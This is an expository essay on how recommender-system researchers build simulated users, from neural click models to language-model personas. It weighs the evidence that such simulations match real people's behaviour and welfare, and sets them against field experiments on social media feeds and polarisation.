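*KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a simulated user from 1.4 million interactions on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. A neural network uses a person's history to predict whether they will click, like, comment on or share each video. The network is trained to give a high probability to what people actually did. The data are better than most because the app had shown people some videos at random, so the log isn't limited to videos selected by an earlier recommendation policy.

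The other parts of this simulated user are mostly hand-written. Each user starts a session with a stock of patience, loses some at every step and leaves when little remains. Zhao and colleagues assume that users lose patience faster when the recommendations are less satisfying, and the designer sets the starting stock, the rate of loss and the level at which users leave. Satisfaction means a reward computed from the predicted clicks and likes. The printed algorithm subtracts this reward from patience, which would make satisfied users leave sooner, but the text describes the opposite rule, which is more plausible. Zhao and colleagues also assume that a higher reward makes the user more likely to return the next day.

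To check realism, Zhao and colleagues measured how well the simulator predicts clicks. Given one video that a person clicked and one that they didn't, it ranks the clicked one higher 72 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a version of RecSim rebuilt on the same data and 50 percent for random guessing. This score would be the same even if the patience rule were wrong or the reward were unrelated to users' satisfaction.

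Virtual-Taobao, the simulated shop mentioned at the start, instead uses two networks. One generates customers and their actions, the other tries to tell them from recorded ones, and training continues until the second network struggles. *SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) notes that Virtual-Taobao's designers tested it online, where policies developed in the simulator did better than conventionally trained ones. This is stronger evidence than predicting held-out clicks, because the simulator is meant to produce good policies. But it supports using the simulated shoppers only as a guide to whatever the live test measured.

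The most careful comparison with live results comes from Google, where Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, simulated people joining YouTube Music. A new listener scrolls through a list of artists, selects some and stops at any point. One network generates the listener's tastes, and another determines at each artist whether the listener selects it and whether they continue. Both networks are trained on the records of earlier listeners. Since nobody can observe a listener's true tastes, the study used the artists each person played longest in their first weeks on the service. This is a sensible stand-in, but it builds into the training data the premise that engagement reveals preference.

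They then tested the simulated listeners on a new policy, which favoured artists that people were likely to select. The networks were trained only on data from the old policy.

| Test of the new policy | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% | −1.02% |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% | −1.25% |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% | −0.78% |

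The simulation came closer to the results after launch than the live experiment did, mainly because the live estimate for selections was imprecise (its 95 percent interval ran from −5.05 to +3.04 percent). In a later test of three settings, the simulation ranked them correctly by selections but not by artists shown. Hsu and colleagues attribute the good performance partly to the new policy not differing radically from those in the training data. They hope that simulation will also predict satisfaction and value to users, but they checked its predictions of selections and artists shown.

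### What the likelihood leaves out

Better data wouldn't close this gap, for a reason that follows from how such models learn. Google's networks learn by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that make the recorded behaviour most probable. With the factors from the RecSim formula, and leaving out those that don't depend on θ, the quantity to maximise is

likelihood(θ) = Σ ∏ p(choice | slate, old state; θ) × p(new state | old state, slate, choice; θ) × p(signals | new state; θ),

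where the sum again runs over the hidden states. The welfare function appears nowhere in this formula. A designer could therefore replace a welfare function W with −W, so that every good outcome became a bad one, and the simulator would fit the log exactly as well as before. The same is true of a log a thousand times as long, and of a live experiment that records only behaviour.

For example, two invented users, Nora and Omar, each choose repeatedly between a prank video and a documentary. Both choose each option with probability proportional to e^pull, where the pull is 2 for pranks and 1 for documentaries. Nora enjoys the pranks, but Omar clicks on them out of habit and regrets each one afterwards.

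| | Prank video | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click, for either user | 73% | 27% |
| Worth to Nora | 2 | 1 |
| Worth to Omar | −1 | 1 |

In 1,000 choices, Nora and Omar will each pick about 731 pranks. The log-likelihood is then about −582 for both the model of Nora and the model of Omar, so no statistical test on these data can favour one over the other. Yet a hundred pranks are worth 200 to Nora and −100 to Omar, while a hundred documentaries are worth 100 to either, so the better feed for Nora is the worse one for Omar.

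Omar's regret might affect his behavior, for instance by shortening his sessions. A model fitted to logs can then learn that people like Omar leave after several pranks. But someone who enjoyed the pranks and went to bed would produce the same pattern. The model can't infer regret from departures without a rule linking the two, and any regret that Omar never acts on won't appear in the logs. In the chocolate and kale environment, satisfaction affected watch time only because the programmers had multiplied the two.

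### One behaviour, several motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which states what the person wants, and a planner, which states how the person gets from wants to actions. Observers see only the actions. For Nora's clicks, possible explanations include these:

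| Planner | Value of prank / documentary | Chance of picking the prank |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to pick what is worth more | 2 / 1 | 73% |
| Tends to pick what is worth less | −2 / −1 | 73% |
| Clicks by a fixed habit, whatever things are worth | 0 / 0, or any other values | 73% |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as a scientist normally would, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that expresses an explanation. Absurd explanations like the lower two need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are always close to the simplest. A preference for simplicity can't be relied on to reject them, and might even reject the truth, because real people have complicated wants and weaknesses. Behaviour alone can't supply the assumptions the observer needs about what people want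 or how they go wrong.

Preferences can still be known. People are often right about what their friends want, and nobody believes that Nora seeks out what she dislikes. But people rule out the absurd explanations using knowledge of human beings that they didn't get from a click log. The third explanation isn't absurd for everyone, since it is more or less true of Omar.

### What a survey adds and costs

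To connect behaviour with welfare, a designer needs a linking assumption, a stated relation between welfare and something observable. KuaiSim has one (satisfaction is the reward from clicks and likes), and so does the YouTube Music simulator (true taste is what people play most). A more direct link uses surveys like the platform ratings discussed earlier:

survey answer = welfare + noise.

This brings welfare into the likelihood through a fourth factor, the probability of each answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the average of sixteen answers about pranks is accurate to within about 0.5. The true values for Nora and Omar are 3 apart, so the two are now easy to tell apart using the model.

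However, this leaves the link itself untested. If Omar is embarrassed and adds 3 to every answer about pranks, his answers look like Nora's again, because the data determine only the sum of his welfare and his bias. Collecting ten thousand answers would remove the noise but not the bias. The link can also fail when every answer is honest, as with the platform ratings.

A second link can help. Perhaps Omar praises the pranks in surveys but also pays for a filter that blocks them. The survey and the payment can't both directly measure his welfare, so at least one link is wrong. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence, because both measures might share a bias. Whichever links designers choose, they are making an assumption about welfare, but at least others can read and dispute it.

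### From persona to stated satisfaction

Language models have an advantage here because the text they learn from, unlike a click log, contains many statements about regret. People write about evenings they wasted on videos and difficult films they were glad to have finished. A model trained on such text can give a plausible account of how Omar feels after his fiftieth prank. In effect, this approach relies on its own linking assumption, that people's written accounts of satisfaction and regret are true to their experience and also apply to the person the model is playing.

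Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, introduced one of the best-known systems of this kind, Agent4Rec. It plays 1,000 users with OpenAI's model gpt-3.5-turbo. Each starts from a real person's film ratings in a public dataset, MovieLens. The program draws 25 of the person's films at random, labels ratings of 3 or more out of 5 as likes and lower ones as dislikes, and has ChatGPT summarise the person's taste in words. It adds three traits calculated from the ratings:

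- activity, or how many films the person rated
- conformity, or how close their ratings are to the average
- diversity, or how many genres they watched

The program assigns each person one of three levels for each trait. It leaves out name, gender, age and occupation, on the assumption that viewing history already contains what matters for taste.

The recommender then presents films page by page. The model, playing this person, picks films to watch, rates them and comments on each. After every page it states how satisfied and how tired the user is and decides whether to go on, taking the activity trait into account. When the user leaves, the model gives an overall rating and the reasons for it in response to an interview prompt. ContextSim, a newer system, uses the question "How satisfied are you with the recommender system you recently interacted with?" The model answers with a number from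 1 to 10 and an explanation.

This process contains no equation for satisfaction, but people's choices still affect the answer. Agent4Rec counts a three-star film as one the person liked, while KuaiSim, applied to the same ratings, counts it as a "hate". The persona summarises what someone watched and rated, so a film they rated highly and later regretted counts as part of their taste. The prompt specifies which feelings the model should report and when. OpenAI chose the training text and trained the model to be a helpful assistant, a role very different from that of a bored customer.

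In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) write that a key advantage of simulation is that it makes assumptions about users more explicit. Simulations with language-model users lose part of this advantage. Anyone can look up RecSim's satisfaction formula and object to it. The corresponding assumption in Agent4Rec is spread over a prompt, a summary and billions of model weights, so researchers can find out what it is only by experiment.

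### Turning one dial

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, did such an experiment. The activity trait should affect only how long a user browses. They took simulated users with low activity, changed that one trait to high and left the tastes alone. They also varied the recommendations by mixing the films that an algorithm ranked highest for the user with those it ranked lowest. Here are the results for Agent4Rec on film data:

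| Share of well-matched films | Pages viewed, low / high activity | Satisfaction out of 10, low / high activity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 / 3.10 | 3.18 / 7.44 |
| 25% | 1.01 / 4.14 | 3.15 / 6.99 |
| 10% | 1.00 / 3.89 | 3.06 / 6.51 |

Changing the activity setting more than doubled stated satisfaction, while replacing most of the good films with bad ones lowered it by less than one point. Stated satisfaction was twice as high for an active user given the worst list as for an inactive user given the best. Changing the conformity or diversity trait had much smaller effects. In a second system, SimUSER, satisfaction also rose with activity.

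Real people don't seem to behave this way. In the film data, those who rated more films gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37. This compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person became more active. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model becomes less selective because it is told to keep browsing. The simulated active users also chose films further from their described tastes.

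They conclude that the satisfaction score is invalid as a measure of recommendation quality, which is a little too strong. Within each activity level, better lists still scored higher, so a researcher who tests two recommenders on the same simulated population could rank them correctly in this case. But the absolute scores mean little, and a comparison between studies with different populations could easily be wrong.

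Kim and colleagues address this by giving the model an explicit standard. They calculate how often a person's five favourite categories appeared in their past sessions, then label each new page as above, near or below that level. The simulated user must leave after two consecutive pages below it. With this rule, activity had less influence on the score. But the rule brings back a hand-written definition of a good page as one that resembles the person's past, so a user hoping to learn to enjoy opera would have to leave after two pages of it.

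### Reactions that nobody wrote down

A language-model user can also do things that no designer thought of. The clearest examples come from ContextSim, which Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*. ContextSim invents a daily life for each user, with activities, places, moods and budgets, and introduces the recommender when the user might plausibly want one. Its model, Qwen3-8B, was also trained to explain why real people made the choices in their records.

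Bougie and colleagues replaced the brand name Neutrogena on a product with an invented one, "Neutrovia", and changed nothing else. After ten rounds, the product had 468 likes under its real name and 332 under the invented one. The program contained no instruction for users to trust familiar brands, whereas a RecSim user would have this preference only if someone had added it.

Click timing is another example. Real users in the film data clicked most in the evening (35 percent of the time) and least in the morning (11 percent). Agent4Rec's users clicked 25 percent of the time at any hour, because nothing in the simulation distinguished morning from night. ContextSim's users clicked 37 percent of the time in the evening and 16 percent in the morning. The researchers had asked for daily schedules but hadn't written a rule that users watch films in the evening.

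For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with a chatbot, which was helpful in about 80 percent of the conversations and deliberately confusing in the others. They trained simulated shoppers only on conversations with the helpful version, then had them talk to the confusing one. The simulated shoppers became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as the human shoppers had. A model that was only given instructions adapted less realistically.

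Such reactions are useful because the worst omissions in a simulator are the ones its designers didn't notice. The equations for the news reader, for example, left out bottled water. The output of a language model playing that reader might well include it, and the designers could then look for the same behaviour in people.

The reactions may still be inaccurate. The extra likes for Neutrogena presumably come from what the model has read about the brand, and the experiment doesn't show whether real shoppers would favor it by 41 percent, by 5 percent, or not at all. An unexpected reaction from a simulated user can provide a good hypothesis, but nobody can say exactly where the reaction came from.

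### Too polite to leave

The training that makes language models helpful seems to affect the users they play. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks that a user needs an AI agent to complete. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to one another in style, and rarely frustrated or vague. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than people, who made finer distinctions.

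Errors of this kind don't always favour the agent. In a similar comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) grouped tasks by difficulty. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 31 percent of American participants. On easier tasks, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated users but only 39 percent of the time with people. A company therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

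The participants in such studies have been told what to want, so they can't lose interest as a real customer does. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this by using records of 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut conversations off at several points, gave a model the conversation so far and a profile of the customer, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

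The simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps too keen for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 steps too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1 percent of their messages and weighing up the purchase in 21.9 percent, compared with 13.5 and 40.1 percent in the simulated versions. The simulated customers hardly ever invented a purchase, but they kept asking about the price where real people said they were busy and stopped replying.

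Chen tried telling the model that it may be bored, curt or impatient, and the average error fell to a fifth. But the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the model now made the buyers too reluctant. The instruction made the model show less interest but didn't help it identify which people were losing interest. The pattern also appeared with a model from a different company.

After a sales pitch, 75 percent of the simulated customers were considering the purchase, compared with 45 percent of the real ones. This finding matters for tests of manipulation, even though a sales conversation differs from a video feed and people don't always benefit from what they buy. If simulated people respond to pressure by considering the offer, a policy that applies pressure will look more effective and less annoying than it is.

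### Do they click like people?

*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) has some of the most impressive results on clicks. It showed the same recommendations to 500 people and 500 simulated users. The people clicked 30.0 percent of the time and the simulated users 29.6 percent. The simulated figure fell to 27.8 percent when the simulated users had no memory of earlier interactions, and to 25.0 percent when they also had no user profile.

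Averages are the easiest thing to match, however. A program that ignored the items and clicked at random three times in ten would get the click rate exactly right. The tests of individual choices by PsyBer-Agent and ContextSim are more demanding:

| Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PsyBer-Agent: match a person's recorded film choice | 27.5% | Agent4Rec, 19.3% |
| ContextSim: tell which films a person has seen, when half are familiar | 82.4% | Guessing, 50% |
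| The same, when one in ten is familiar | 71.2% | Always answering "not seen", 90% |
| ContextSim: predict a shopper's exact next action | 35.4% | SimUSER, 24.2% |

The newer systems are clearly better than the older ones, but they still get most individual choices wrong. When familiar films are rare, ContextSim makes more mistakes than a program that always predicts "no". These errors may not matter much for comparing recommenders, provided they cancel out. Bougie and colleagues tested this by simulating 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, using only information from before each experiment began. ContextSim's estimates of how many pages people would visit correlated with the real results better than any rival simulator's.

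Simulated populations also tend to be less varied than real ones. Agent4Rec and SimUSER give fewer low film ratings than people do, though ContextSim comes closer to the real spread. In the clothes-shopping study, a program using only single words and word pairs distinguished simulated conversations from human ones 92 percent of the time, and a trained language model did so 99 percent of the time. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave ContextSim's behaviour on film data 4.6 out of 5 for human likeness. A high score from an untrained judge is weak evidence, because Meshi and colleagues found that one could barely distinguish people from simulations (57 percent), although the studies covered different systems and tasks.

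Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, make the same complaint about simulations of whole societies. They reviewed the field and found that many studies rely on subjective judgements of whether the simulated people seem believable. They also expect language models to make the old problem of validation worse, because it is hard to see why they behave as they do.

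Simulated users have been tested less over long sessions. PsyBer-Agent's comparison with other simulators covered ten decisions per user, and its claims extend only to the session lengths tested. Chen's method supplies the real conversation up to each point, which makes the comparison fair but prevents errors from building up. In ContextSim, 84 percent of decisions fitted the user's persona and situation, against 22 percent for Agent4Rec, but GPT-4o was again the judge. Studying a recommender that changes tastes over months would require simulated users that stay realistic for thousands of steps, and none of these results comes close to showing that they do.

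### Has anyone checked satisfaction?

PsyBer-Agent has a variable called emotional satisfaction, E, which runs from 0 to 1. After each item, it moves 35 percent of the way towards a target:

new E = E + 0.35 × (target − E).

If E is 0.4 and the target is 0.8, the new value is 0.54. A fixed rule calculates the target from how well the item fits the user's tastes, how pleasantly surprising it is and how popular it is with others. So one of the newest language-model users has the same kind of satisfaction variable as RecSim's users had in 2019. Zhang, Shen and colleagues took the ideas from psychology but chose the formulas themselves. They measured how consistently their system follows these formulas, and they state that this doesn't show that E corresponds to anything in a person's mind. They also say that the comparison with 500 people doesn't show that the system can predict satisfaction.

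The evaluation of ContextSim came closer to measuring real satisfaction. Bougie and colleagues used the simulator to choose settings for a working recommender, then deployed them. The reported satisfaction score was 4.24, compared with 3.82 for the original settings and 4.09 for settings chosen with SimUSER. This is good evidence that the simulator helped to improve the score. But the experiment didn't test whether a simulated user's stated satisfaction matches that of the person it represents. Viewing and liking also rose, so a simulator that predicted only engagement correctly could have led to the same settings. Bougie and colleagues also list satisfaction among their "engagement metrics".

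The clothes-shopping study collected what such a test requires. After each task, participants went back over the conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at every turn. Meshi and colleagues compared these reports with the judgements of a language model that read the transcripts, and with those of other people who read them:

| Comparison of satisfaction ratings | Rank correlation |
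|---|---|
| Language model and the shopper | 0.165 |
| Outside readers and the shopper | 0.155 |
| Language model and outside readers | 0.579 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.165 means the model would rank two moments correctly by satisfaction about 58 percent of the time. Outside readers did no better. The model and the outside readers agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the person who had the experience, so a developer who checked the model against outside readers, as is usual, would conclude that it measures satisfaction fairly well.

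Meshi and colleagues used the same kind of judge to score their simulated shoppers' satisfaction. They consider it reliable enough for comparing large groups, and its scores did reflect people's preference for the helpful chatbot, though the scores exaggerated the difference. They can't show that the simulated shoppers have the right feelings at the right moments. The human reports have limits too, since the participants were paid to shop for things they might not have wanted.

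The result was even less encouraging in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of AI research assistants for scholars. The study tested whether four language models could predict which outputs real users would like, given the papers and notes those users could see. Each disliked output came with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would be right two times out of three. None of the models did better than that.

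There is even less evidence on preference change. In *SUBER*, Corecco and colleagues use the language model's rating of an item as the recommender's reward and represent changing tastes by adding random noise to the ratings. These random changes can't show how a recommender affects tastes. Bougie and colleagues write that long-running feeds may require another component to model lasting changes in preference, and that this matters most when a simulator trains policies that influence users over time. SimUSER's ratings did shift with exposure, but none of these studies tracked real people's tastes over weeks of recommendations and compared the changes with those in their simulated counterparts.

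Even a match would not show whether people welcome the change. A researcher can ask a music fan simulated by a language model whether they want to become an opera lover, which isn't possible with a user represented only by coordinates. The model will reply fluently and give reasons, but if the persona consists of 25 ratings and three traits, the reply will have to come mostly from what other people have written about opera.

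## What can experiments on people show that a simulator cannot?

Researchers can experiment on people without writing a transition model. They change what one randomly chosen group sees, leave another group's feed alone, and compare the two groups. The result can contradict any of their assumptions about how people respond. Some recent experiments test whether engagement and welfare diverge, and others test whether recommenders change what people want or believe.

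### Tweets people would rather not see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 people installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. They then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

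The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the answers normally vary. A rise of 0.2 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |
| User feels angry | +0.27 SD |
| User feels happy | +0.12 SD |
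| Tweet expresses hostility to the user's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| User's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 SD |

Across all tweets, engagement ranking matched users' stated preferences slightly better than newest-first order, but for political tweets it did worse. Milli and colleagues also mention Twitter's own tests, in which engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the ranking that increased time on the site showed users political tweets they wanted less than those in newest-first order. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that engagement is welfare, but it fits the weaker claim that engagement is a sign of welfare whose reliability depends on the content.

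Stated preferences have problems too. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets that user rated highest. It contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better.

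### Paid to leave

Researchers can also test the premise by taking the product away. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a random subset to do it before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who left watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but they were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment.

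The payment they wanted for staying off Facebook for a month also fell, by 14 percent according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* Someone who had wanted $100 would now accept $86. Economists normally treat such a price as the value of the service to that person. But we can't tell from the prices alone why they fell. These users may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, in which case the first price was a mistake. Or the break may have weakened a habit, in which case their tastes changed and neither price is more correct.

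The effect on well-being has held up in later studies, though it is small. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran two experiments before the 2020 US election, with about 35,000 people in total according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). Some participants left the platform for six weeks and others for only the first. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, the Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* describes a similar experiment during the 2022 French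 presidential election and combines it with earlier ones to estimate an average gain of 0.05 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to the 52nd.

Even this small gain is hard to reconcile with Kleinberg's model of the two selves, in which people stay away from a platform that isn't worth visiting. Either people overestimate what they will get from a visit, or the index leaves out things they rightly value, such as following the news.

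Deactivating an account removes friends, groups and advertisements along with the recommender, so deactivation experiments can't show how much of the effect is due to ranking. To measure that, researchers have to change what the platform shows people while those people keep using it.

### When the ranking changes, do beliefs?

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. One of the colleagues, Allison Chaney, had earlier simulated how recommenders make users alike. In three of the experiments, people watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video for one group, and two did for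 the other.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos among those liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher than with balanced recommendations, and the share of conservative videos among those conservatives chose was 12 points higher. Random choice would have produced a difference of about 12 points. Attitudes to the policies barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the significant effects were 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in just one of the three experiments. The samples were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. A fourth experiment assigned some people increasingly extreme videos, and Liu and colleagues report no substantial effect on their attitudes either. But the average session lasted only 23 minutes, and they stress that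 they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

Hostile posts seem to have more influence on how people feel about each other. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved such posts down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, and each group had its own comparison group. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder.

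The change in mood was short-lived. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness when asked in the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent on X or rates of reposting and liking.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own algorithmic feed or to a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Because 24 percent had already been using the newest-first feed, the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

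| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Low well-being | +0.03 SD (not significant) | +0.01 SD (not significant) |

The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think switching it off had no comparable effect because people keep following the accounts it introduced to them, so its influence continues in the newest-first feed. But people who had deliberately chosen the newest-first feed may also differ from the rest in ways the study couldn't measure.

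The longest of these trials is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. Some were in a comparison group, and the others each got one of five alternative rankings, which did things like promote constructive posts or add news from politically varied sources. On average, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

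### Where simulated users went wrong

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, news readers become keener on their own side's articles when the recommender shows them the other side's. If people's attitudes worked like this, balanced recommendations should have polarised the YouTube participants more than slanted ones, but the few significant differences were in the opposite direction. In the six-month trial, adding politically varied news reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 SD. But Piccardi and colleagues cite field experiments in which exposure to the other party's content had effects in both directions. These trials also measured attitudes, whereas the simulated readers changed what they clicked. So this reaction may be right for some people and topics, but it is a poor default for every partisan user.

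Simulated users also change too fast. In Carroll's simulation, users' tastes lie on a circle and can move far around it in ten steps, whereas watching five videos did not change most real viewers' opinions. Designers often speed up change to keep simulations short, but this makes it impossible to infer the size of a real effect from a simulated one.

The experiment on X provides a sharper test. If people's views followed whatever the recommender currently shows them, equally fast in both directions, switching the algorithm off should have shifted views by about −0.12 SD. The estimate was +0.02, and its P value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. This model is therefore wrong if the two groups of users are otherwise alike.

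The mere-exposure rule for how views change might still be correct, however. People could be adapting to what they see, as the rule assumes, while still seeing much the same content because of the accounts they follow. RecSim's sample users have no list of followed accounts, so a designer who relied on them would have missed this. A simulator can include such a list once somebody knows that it matters.

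Some simulations have correctly predicted the direction of an effect. Stray and colleagues cite earlier work, including an agent-based simulation of social media, suggesting that different rankings could reduce polarisation. Their own rankings did reduce it, but only slightly.

No experiment on people has tested the most worrying prediction, that recommenders that plan far ahead will push users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. None of the experiments in this section varied how far ahead the recommender plans. Google's live trial of SlateQ did, but it didn't measure viewers' tastes.

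### Experiments need a welfare function too

Did the five alternative rankings make people better off? Stray and colleagues announced ten primary outcomes before analysing the data, and the results conflict:

| Measure | Average effect of the five rankings |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 SD |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Quality of reported experiences on social media | −0.038 SD |
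| Well-being | No detectable effect |
| Active time per day | X +0.32 minutes, Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20 |

People who care most about a less hostile society will consider this a modest success, while those who judge a feed by its users' experiences will consider it a modest failure. The conflict is clearest for the ranking that added news. It was one of only two that significantly reduced hostility when considered separately, but it also lowered the experience score by 0.068 SD, the largest fall Stray and colleagues report for any single ranking.

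The Chinese field experiment mentioned at the start raises the same problem of relying on a single number. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on a short-video app in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The app ranked these videos slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. In a sample of 200,000 people, half of them from the group that got the higher ranking, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Engagement remained higher for weeks.

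Luo, Yao and Zhang, who ran the study, argue that the recommender had underestimated how much people like celebrity videos and learned this from how users responded to the campaign. They describe the result as a better match between content and users, which is true if people's viewing shows what is good for them. Yet the company ran the campaign because it considered so much late-night use unhealthy. The study measured usage and the content of people's feeds, so the data can't show whether anyone slept worse or was glad to have stayed up.

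An experiment can refute a user model by observation alone, but refuting a welfare function also requires a judgement about which measure counts. If a model predicted less late-night use than was observed, it is wrong about the users in the experiment. Usage data can't refute the view that more viewing is better for people, though. Even a measured loss of sleep would count against that view only for somebody who accepts that sleep matters more than the extra videos.

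Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for this judgement. If a recommender has already changed someone's tastes, their survey answers reflect the changed tastes, so the conflict between initial and final preferences remains. The change may also have happened before the study began. Three-quarters of Gauthier's participants were already using X's algorithm when they joined the study, and what such people say they want may partly reflect what the algorithm has shown them.

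The newest-first feed isn't a neutral baseline either. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the newest-first feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who hadn't. Milli and colleagues, who used a newest-first timeline as their baseline, acknowledge that the algorithm may have influenced it over the years.

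### How long is long enough?

The typical user of the Chinese app gets about 400 videos a day. If each video counts as a step, the 10,000 to 100,000 steps that Mladenov and colleagues had in mind for real users would take 25 to 250 days.

| Experiment | Duration of the changed feed | Approximate exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Up to 5 videos |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | 1,100 posts |
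| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Not recorded in full |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | 196 million items across all participants |

The YouTube and hostile-post experiments were too short to reveal change this slow. Stray and colleagues believe their trial probably captured the full effect, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. They cite the Google paper on chocolate and kale for this, but that paper's evidence for slow change concerned engagement. Political attitudes or tastes could take longer to settle than clicks.

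Small effects also require large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, a simple comparison needs about

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / d)².

For d = 0.12, the shift in political views on X, this is about 1,100 people, and for d = 0.05, the estimated benefit of leaving Facebook, it is about 6,300. Surveying everybody beforehand reduces these numbers, but there can still be a real effect when a study reports "no significant effect". In the experiment on X, the result for low well-being after switching the algorithm on implies an interval of about −0.04 to +0.10 SD. This interval includes harm as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook for several weeks.

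Ethics also limits what researchers can show people, whereas they can show a simulated user conspiracy theories without harming anyone. Liu and colleagues considered videos about white nationalism, ISIS and vaccine scepticism, which all feature in fears about radicalisation, but chose ordinary policy debates because of the ethical implications. Their reassuring result therefore comes from milder content than the kind people worry about most.

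When a trial risks harm, participants have to agree to it. Piccardi and colleagues obtained consent before adding an average of 10.9 hostile posts a day to some people's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues obtained both consent and approval from an ethics committee, and used only settings that X already offered.

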